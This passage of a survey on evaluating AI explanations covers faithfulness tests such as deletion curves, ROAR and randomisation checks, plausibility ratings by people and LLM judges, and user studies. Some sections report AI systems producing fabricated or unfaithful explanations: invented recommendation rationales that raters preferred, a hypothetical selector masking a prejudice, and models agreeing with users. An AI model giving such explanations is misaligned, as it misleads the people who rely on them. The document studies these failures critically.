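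An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it, has the lowest when features are deleted one at a time. The Shapley values that SHAP approximates have the lowest under a particular distribution over groups of features. This helps in choosing a method for a given purpose, but a low infidelity has no clear meaning unless the paper also describes the changes.

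### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers usually remove pixels step by step and plot how the classifier's score changes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used an early version of this test. It divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them with random values, starting with the squares that the heat map marked as most relevant. If the heat map is good, the score should fall faster than it does when the squares are replaced in random order.

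*RISE* (2018) uses two measures of faithfulness. For *deletion*, the tester removes pixels from the image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under this curve, and a small area is better because it means that the probability dropped sharply early on. For *insertion*, the tester starts with the image's content removed and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

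In the deletion test, the tester has to replace each deleted pixel with something, such as black, the average colour or random noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with one image classifier and over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed substantially when the replacement changed.

They also proved that this happens in a very simple model, which multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose pixel A has weight 2 and value 0.1, and pixel B has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting A to zero changes the output by 0.2, and setting B to zero changes it by 0.9, so B matters more. If the tester instead adds random noise that averages 0.5, the output changes by 1.0 on average for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more, even though the model and its weights are the same. Methods that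 multiply the gradient by the input are therefore optimal when the test sets pixels to zero, and methods that use the gradient alone are optimal when it adds noise.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find that reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike anything in the training data, because the test starts from a nearly empty picture. They suspect the measure mostly rewards methods for quickly making the picture look normal again.

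### Inputs the model has never seen

Every test that deletes parts of an input has the same problem. It produces inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained, such as a review that reads "The jokes are not funny and the plot is" or a photograph with thousands of black pixels. Statisticians call such inputs out of distribution, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's output on them as extrapolation. If confidence falls after a deletion, the model may have lost information it was using, or the drop may only reflect how unusual the damaged input is.

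Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network that they trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still present, but the original network could not use it.

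Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this objection. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features is undoubtedly what lowered its confidence. A model that was familiar with damaged inputs would be a different model. In their view, the real problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

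One example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with a blank token and compares the model's outputs. But the model never saw the blank token with a label, so the training data didn't determine its output for that token. Every importance score measured this way therefore depends partly on an arbitrary output.

One proposal is to show the model reduced inputs during training. For every training text, one study added a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the faithfulness scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36, which suggests that some of the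 ordinary model's high score came from its sensitivity to unusual inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar approach that caused no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

This remedy has the advantage of testing the same model that people will use. But it works only for someone who can retrain the model before deployment, so an outside auditor cannot apply it to a finished model.

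Hase and colleagues also showed that a program can search for explanations that score well. They allowed each explanation method about 1,000 model runs per explanation. One method tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A good score is therefore weak support for a method tuned to that score, unless there is a separate reason to trust the measure. Hase and colleagues accept such tuning once the model has trained on reduced inputs.

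Another remedy is to replace the deleted part with something realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to replace the important pixels with content that the classifier might plausibly encounter. But the tester then depends on a second model, which also needs to be validated. Picard and colleagues found that realistic filling did not solve the problem for images. When Hase and colleagues filled gaps in text with a language model's guesses, their classifiers were regularly more than 10 points less accurate than with the best simple replacement. Plausible words may add misleading evidence.

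### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar inputs by retraining after the deletion. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour. The shares were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each condition.
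4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method, because it found the pixels that carried the information.

The experiments used three large image datasets and compared 18 variants of attribution methods with two controls that ignore the model. One control ranked pixels at random, and the other used an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

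Three popular methods did worse than random ranking at every share of pixels removed: Gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only the positive signals when tracing the output back to the pixels). All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

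The main objection is that the retrained network is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the same information may have been available elsewhere in the image.

That second possibility is serious because it means ROAR can give a bad score to a correct explanation. For the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful attribution highlights the snow, so ROAR removes it and trains a new network. The new network can learn to use the animals' faces instead, so its accuracy may barely fall, and the attribution would score badly. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

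Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. They made examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced the model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features started to be deleted. They took this as proof that ROAR had correctly identified a terrible ranking. But their formula gives all 16 features a large amount of common noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably did rely on the 12, and if so, the ranking was more faithful than it looked.

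Retraining also lets the new network use the locations of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an attribution method marks the outline of the bird in each photograph, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize. A later test called ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the network, partly to reduce this leak of information.

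Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring finished heat maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring uses no information about the model and so cannot make a map more informative about it.

The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so scattered deletions remove little of it, while a solid block can remove an entire head or wing. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random still reached 62% accuracy. When Song and colleagues instead deleted one random rectangle of the same size, accuracy was 5%, although neither deletion used any information about the model. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95%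 of the variation in ROAR results, depending on the dataset and the share removed. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. The evidence comes from images, and the bias could differ for text.

As a compromise, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the original model on inputs with random parts missing, and use that copy to score every attribution method. During the test, they never delete more of an input than was missing in training. The random gaps give no information about the label, and nobody has to train a new network for each method. In their experiments, F-Fidelity ranked explanations that they had deliberately degraded by known amounts more accurately than earlier measures did. However, the method tests the copy, which still differs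 slightly from the original model.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heat maps of an image's important pixels, without using deletion. They reasoned that if an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation.

The *parameter* test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new heat maps with the original. The *data* test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same map whether the network was trained on real or shuffled labels, the map cannot show how images relate to labels. A doctor, for instance,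 would learn nothing about a diagnosis from a map that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the parameter test, their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

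The maps from Integrated Gradients and from the product of gradient and input still looked like the original bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the prediction and which against, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change because, as Adebayo and colleagues explain, multiplying by the input makes the image visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

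Passing the checks is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that used the network's weights only to generate random noise would pass, since new weights would give new noise. Plain gradients passed the checks but did worse than random on ROAR.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. If a picture contains one object, maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the modified check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome can depend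 on how the weights are randomised. A failure therefore shows that a map was insensitive to the model on those images and under that randomisation, but doesn't prove that the method never reflects what a model learned.

### What researchers still use

These tests are still in use despite the disputes. Picard and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as the most popular measures of faithfulness for attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as its three main examples, and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

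ROAR also remains in wide use, according to the 2026 version of the paper by Song and colleagues. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores rather than abandoning ROAR. Some newer work still relies on deletion but carries it out differently. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), on systems that flag unusual events in video, regenerates the input without the supposedly important content and uses random deletion of the same amount as a control.

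Researchers still run the randomisation checks on new image classifiers, and they sometimes read too much into the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps for its classifier changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the parts of the image the model really uses. The check shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

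Papers often report several measures of faithfulness, which is sensible but does not settle which method is most faithful. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree. For now, a claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another means little unless the reader knows which test was used, what replaced the deleted parts of the input, and how a random explanation scored.

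## How is plausibility judged, and what does it show about the model?

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people can judge whether an explanation convinces them. Researchers compare a rationale with words that people have marked, ask people for ratings, or have people or a language model score the explanation using a list of criteria with scoring instructions. None of these methods involves running the explained model again, so they are simple but can reveal little about that model.

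### Overlap with words that people marked

DeYoung and colleagues measure overlap in two ways. Suppose an annotator read the earlier review, "The jokes are not funny and the plot is dull", and marked "are not funny" and "plot is dull", while the rationale consists of "not funny" and "dull".

*Token F1* counts single words. Precision is the share of the rationale's words that the annotator also marked, here 3 of 3. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that appear in the rationale, here 3 of 6. F1 combines the two:

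F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

*Intersection-over-union* compares two whole phrases by dividing the number of words they share by the number of words that appear in either. It is 2/3 for "not funny" and "are not funny", and 1/3 for "dull" and "plot is dull". DeYoung and colleagues require a value above 0.5 for a match, so only the first pair matches. With one of the two phrases matched, precision, recall and phrase-level F1 are all 0.5.

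This rationale lost points only because the annotator marked longer phrases. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, and it is better to compare scores with how well people agree with each other. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, individual annotators averaged a token F1 of 0.62 against their group's majority vote. A method that scores 0.62 there agrees with the majority about as well as a person does.

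Herrewijnen and colleagues object to using a single reference explanation. Because their backgrounds and values differ, two people may label the same post as hate speech for different reasons, or disagree about the label. They recommend accepting several valid explanations, fitting the measure to the task, and validating it with domain experts. One simple version would compare a rationale with those of several annotators and keep the best score. If one annotator marks only "not funny" and another only "dull", the rationale "dull" would score 1, although it scores 0 against the first annotator. The drawback is that almost any rationale will match someone's if there are enough annotators.

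### Ratings by people

Explanations written as sentences are harder to compare word by word, so researchers usually ask people to rate them from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Raters often disagree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

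In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to rate how informative and clear some explanations were. Agreement between the workers, measured by alpha, was 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, trained them with examples of good and bad explanations, and gave them a qualifying test. Alpha rose to 0.721. But the training taught the students to apply the researchers' standard, so their agreement doesn't show that ordinary readers would like the same explanations.

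Expertise can change the ratings too. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a lay person, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, tested for such differences in 2025. They took 20 exchanges in which users had asked a system about a loan decision or a prediction of diabetes risk. The system had answered from templates, and a GPT model wrote a second answer from the same information. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5:

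| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay raters: template | Lay raters: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts found the language model's answers more plausible than the templates but less factually correct. Lay raters scored the language model's answers higher on correctness, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.42). The two groups gave the language model's answers almost the same correctness score but disagreed about the templates, which Feustel and colleagues describe as sometimes technical and unpolished. The lay raters may therefore have marked down accurate text because it was hard to read, rather than overrated the language model's answers because they were fluent.

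Ratings of factual correctness were also very noisy. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, alpha was only 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people. Experts rated the language model's explanations of SHAP scores 2.35 and the templates' 4.55, which was the clearest result. Lay raters still preferred the model's explanations, even though it had made real mistakes. It sometimes misread the system's charts, which used an unusual direction for positive and negative bars, although the prompt explained the change.

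Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend considering raters' expertise when collecting and assessing plausibility ratings. Here, a single average over all 20 people would have hidden the experts' doubts about correctness.

### Rubrik's CUBE

A rubric replaces a general impression with specific questions. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, designed one for explanations, modelled on those that teachers use to mark essays. It sorts explanations into three types, each with everything the previous type has and something more:

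| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action, such as choosing answer D, and a reason | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence | Also plausibility |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals and qualifiers | Also a clear stance |

The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions from the top of the table and stops at the first type whose requirements the explanation does not fully meet. An explanation with excellent evidence but too many words is therefore a "bad commentary", and the evaluator never considers its evidence. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted a general rubric. As a result, an explanation can get top marks without being faithful.

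The accompanying dataset, CUBE, contains 26,420 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions on common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays by learners of English. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 24,000 of the explanations. Seven people, three of them professionals in language assessment, wrote the other 2,420. Two human experts and GPT-4o scored 920 explanations with the rubric, and GPT-4o alone scored another 4,140, so most of the dataset has no quality scores.

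A measure designed for the rubric's nested structure put the two experts' agreement at 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual questions. With GPT-4o as a third evaluator, the figures were 0.84 and 0.86. But language models tended to favour the label "justification", which can inflate this measure. A second measure, meant to correct for that, gave a score of 0.48. Neither measure is comparable with alpha.

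Most explanations were justifications, and few were bad. Wordiness was by far the most common fault in the bad commentaries that language models wrote, at about 97% for open models and 99% for closed ones. A typical example repeated details from the question. Explanations written by people more often lacked coherence or, among the professionals, had poor grammar.

In three of the four tasks, wrong answers tended to come with commentaries and correct ones with justifications. The fallacy questions showed the opposite pattern, so the type of explanation does not reliably show that an answer is right. The quality of the explanation does not either. The language models chose the correct essay grade only 48% of the time, yet few of their explanations failed, so many of those that passed supported a wrong grade.

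### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is much cheaper than human raters. Huang and colleagues paid $450 for 30 hours of work by trained raters, and $2 for ChatGPT to rate the same 300 explanations in two hours. ChatGPT's ratings had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.85 with the raters' scores. It could usually separate good explanations from bad ones but did worse on the full seven-point scale.

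Results for newer models are still inconclusive. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compared 14 LLM judges with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. The judge that agreed most with the people, a version of Grok 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with their ratings and an alpha of 0.45. Larger models generally did better than small ones. But the people hardly agreed with one another, with alphas from 0.04 to 0.11, so there was no single human opinion for a judge to match.

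*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people, pooled across four explanations and eight criteria. The correlation could be high because people and GPT-5.4 both give some criteria, such as clarity, higher scores than others, even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. Within single criteria, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations, which is too few to draw much from.

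Agreement seems to depend on the question and the judge:

- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) covers 24 explanations of software failures. LLM judges mostly agreed with people about whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action. They agreed less about brevity, on which the people were never unanimous.
- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), the judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert about rationales for 30 court documents, and often disagreed with each other about the same document.
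- In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of three judges correlated significantly with a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, so the comparison was probably too small to rule out moderate agreement. Two judges agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy, while the third showed no correlation with either.

LLM judges also have biases, some of which people share. In the film study, both LLMs and people gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to text that was harder to read. Wordiness was the main fault in the CUBE result, but that rubric includes a direct question about conciseness, so whether length helps or hurts a rating can depend on the questions used. LLM judges may also favour text written by their own model family. Because GPT-4o had written some of the CUBE explanations, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues let it answer the rubric's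 separate questions but not give a final verdict.

The role assigned to a judge also affects its scores. When Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to respond as an end user with no technical background, it gave lower scores for simplicity and clarity than when it played a developer or data scientist. They averaged over all the roles in their main comparison with people, so that comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 plays any of the roles accurately.

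They also asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely each explanation reflected the explained model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the correlation between these ratings and the results of a deletion test was −0.13, which is close to none. The ratings did correlate with the explanations' stability (0.66 to 0.75), but this may only reflect that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings. The prompt named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on what it had learned about SHAP in training. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people whether an explanation is faithful also applies to an LLM judge that sees only the explanation and a short description of the model.

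### Why a convincing explanation may be unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". They imagine a court that uses a model to predict whether someone will reoffend. A strange explanation might make the judge suspicious of the prediction, but a convincing false one gives the judge no reason to check, and someone may be punished because of it.

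The film study shows how easily ratings can favour an invented explanation. The recommender followed links between films, so it might recommend a drama to a user who had watched *Interstellar*, which is also a drama. A language model wrote one set of explanations after receiving this path. For another set, the model received the recommended film's title, a note that the user knew nothing about recommender systems, and an instruction to make the system more transparent. This prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, so the model made them up.

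People rated the invented explanations highest of the five sets, with an average of 3.63 out of 5, and the explanations based on the real path lowest, with 3.12. A company that chose its explanations by these ratings would therefore have chosen the invented ones. The LLM judges ranked the invented explanations second and also put the path-based ones last. Length probably affected the ratings, since the path-based explanations averaged a single sentence. Participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, and real users might notice more of the inventions.

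*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can argue persuasively for either side. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against was that many people share theirs. On a five-point scale, supporting arguments raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and LLM judges' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0. Arguments against the correct answers lowered people's ratings by more than a point. The raters were judging answers rather than explanations of a model, but if a model can argue well for either answer, a good argument is weak evidence of why it chose one.

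Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other reasons. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system designed to give plausible explanations therefore serves a different goal from its user's, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue.

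An attribution formula has no incentives, but developers can create something similar by training a system to copy human explanations. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a selector picks words from a film review, and a predictor labels the review from those words alone. The developers have trained the selector to choose words that people would mark. It receives this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

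Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews so strongly that replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive. People rarely mark a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the selector sends only "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. The selected word could match the human marking perfectly, and the predictor did see only that word. But the user would think the system had made an innocent mistake about one negative word, when it had actually relied on a prejudice.

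Language models are under similar pressure. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers optimise them to give coherent, helpful answers, and that the models tend to agree with their users. People are then more likely to accept explanations that fit what they already believe, and may therefore overlook errors.

### Why measure plausibility anyway

People have to understand an explanation, and accept it to some extent, before they can use it. In the dialogue study, experts rated the templates 4.54 for factual correctness, but lay people rated them only 2.49 for usefulness. A developer who tested only for accuracy would have missed that problem.

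A single plausibility rating can conflate understanding an explanation with being convinced by it. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that what matters is whether users understand the steps the model took. Users can then decide for themselves whether those steps are reasonable. On this view, developers should try to improve clarity ratings but not try to make people agree with the model.

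Plausibility ratings are safest for comparing different presentations of the same facts. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to put faithful but technical explanations into ordinary language, with restricted prompts and a separate check for omitted or invented content. That check has to come before readers rate the wording. Otherwise a developer could choose an inaccurate explanation because readers prefer it, as lay people preferred the misreadings of SHAP charts to the accurate version.

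## Do explanations help people predict a model or decide better?

Researchers test whether explanations are useful by comparing how well people do a task with and without them. The task is usually to predict the model's output, to make a decision with the model's advice, or to catch the model's errors. People shown older kinds of explanation, such as feature attributions, have mostly done little better than people shown only the model's output. Explanations written by language models have helped a great deal in some recent trials and not at all in others.

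### Three tasks and their controls

Simulatability tests take two forms. In *forward simulation*, people study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input, such as whether the model that refused the $92,000 loan would approve $60,000. In both forms, people predict what the model will do, whether or not the model is right.

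In the control condition, people should see the same examples and outputs without explanations, so that researchers don't credit the explanations with something people learned from the examples. Results can also be misleadingly good if the explanations give away the model's answer, as LIME does when it comes with a predicted probability, or if the model is usually right, because people can then score well by solving the task themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by explaining different inputs from those in the forward test and by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

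When people make decisions with an AI's advice, the control group should see the advice without an explanation. A comparison with unaided people would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Ideally, the control group also sees the AI's confidence, which is easy to provide and may help as much as an explanation.

Even with the right control, the result can mislead if the AI is much more accurate than the people, because anything that makes them follow it will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should help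 people and AI together do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance.

To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers show participants an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and ask whether it is correct. This test fails if participants can solve the problem themselves, since they can then ignore the explanation. It also needs plenty of wrong answers, so researchers often make the AI wrong 40% or 50% of the time, which may make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. Researchers also have to count the correct answers that participants reject, because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error.

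### Agreement and recovery

The same problem affects decisions with advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two separate measures. *Agreement with correct advice* is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. *Error recovery* is how often they reject the AI's answer and choose the correct one when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of the cases, then

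accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

Suppose an AI is right about 60 of 100 loan applications. One loan officer always follows it and gets 60 right. Another follows it on 40 of the 60 applications it got right and corrects 20 of its 40 errors, and so also gets 60 right. Both officers need help noticing the AI's errors, but the second also needs better reasons to accept its good advice.

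An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise agreement and lower recovery. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this will look like an improvement because agreement gets 95% of the weight in the formula. If the AI later becomes less accurate, the same explanation could do harm.

Someone who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway still counts as agreeing with it, so researchers who want to measure the advice's influence need to record people's answers before showing them the advice. When there are more than two options, people can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so a recovery rate of 40% does not mean that people followed the other 60% of the wrong advice.

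### Early trials

Hase and Bansal tested simulatability with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted the same outputs before and after seeing explanations. The explanations came from LIME and four other methods, including one that showed the known example most similar to the input (a "prototype").

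Before seeing explanations, participants were right 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME improved their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by almost 10 points. No other gains were statistically significant, including those from a method that combined all the explanations.

The estimates had margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits. The two positive results are also less certain than they look, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would appear significant by chance even if explanations did nothing. Some of the gain could have come from practice, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

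One example from the study shows why even an accurate explanation may not help. The model labelled a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "rich with human events" with "vibrant with devoid events". One explanation was a rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" almost always get a positive label. The rule no longer applied once the word was gone, so people could not use it to predict that the model would label the changed review as negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

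Predicting a model is usually a *proxy task*, a stand-in for what people actually want to do with the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with a real one in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each had more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement, while in the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

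One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. In the proxy task, people did equally well with both (64%), and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time, against 48% for those who saw ingredients. For instance, if the AI had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries, photographs of fries could make the mistake obvious.

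This difference would hardly show up in overall accuracy. When the advice was right, people shown similar meals were right 78% of the time, and people shown ingredients 81%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy comes to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the preferences differed because the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while the real task let them skip them. A small follow-up, in which 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, gave some support for this. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. But the proxy task also told participants the true fat content, so attention was not the only difference between the experiments.

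Explanations improved overall accuracy in the real task. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's advice, and 74% with advice and an explanation. But people given both still did slightly worse than the AI alone. The statistical test also treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which made the benefit of explanations look more certain than it was.

Bansal and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 1,626 participants and AIs about as accurate as people. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. For the reviews, the other groups also saw words or phrases highlighted by LIME or an expert. For the LSAT, they saw short arguments that one of the researchers had prepared, partly from a textbook. Participants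 earned a bonus for each correct answer and, for the reviews, an extra bonus for beating the AI.

The control group, which saw the AI's recommendation and confidence but no explanation, did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, the control group's accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Accuracy was 88% for people who also saw highlights for the recommended label. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

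For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, these explanations improved accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing those errors taught them to be sceptical. The researchers also tried explaining both possible labels whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

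Other studies from this period had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions tended to help people choose between two options, but explanations added no particular benefit. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which they called an initial synthesis. They found no effect on performance from adding explanations to AI predictions. However, the average effect can also be near zero when explanations help on one task and hurt on another.

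Poor reporting adds to the uncertainty. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of heat maps on images. Only 47 compared people who saw the maps with people who didn't, and only 36 reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed. Haag (2026) still describes the evidence on explanations as inconsistent, with some studies finding improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

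### Explanations written by language models

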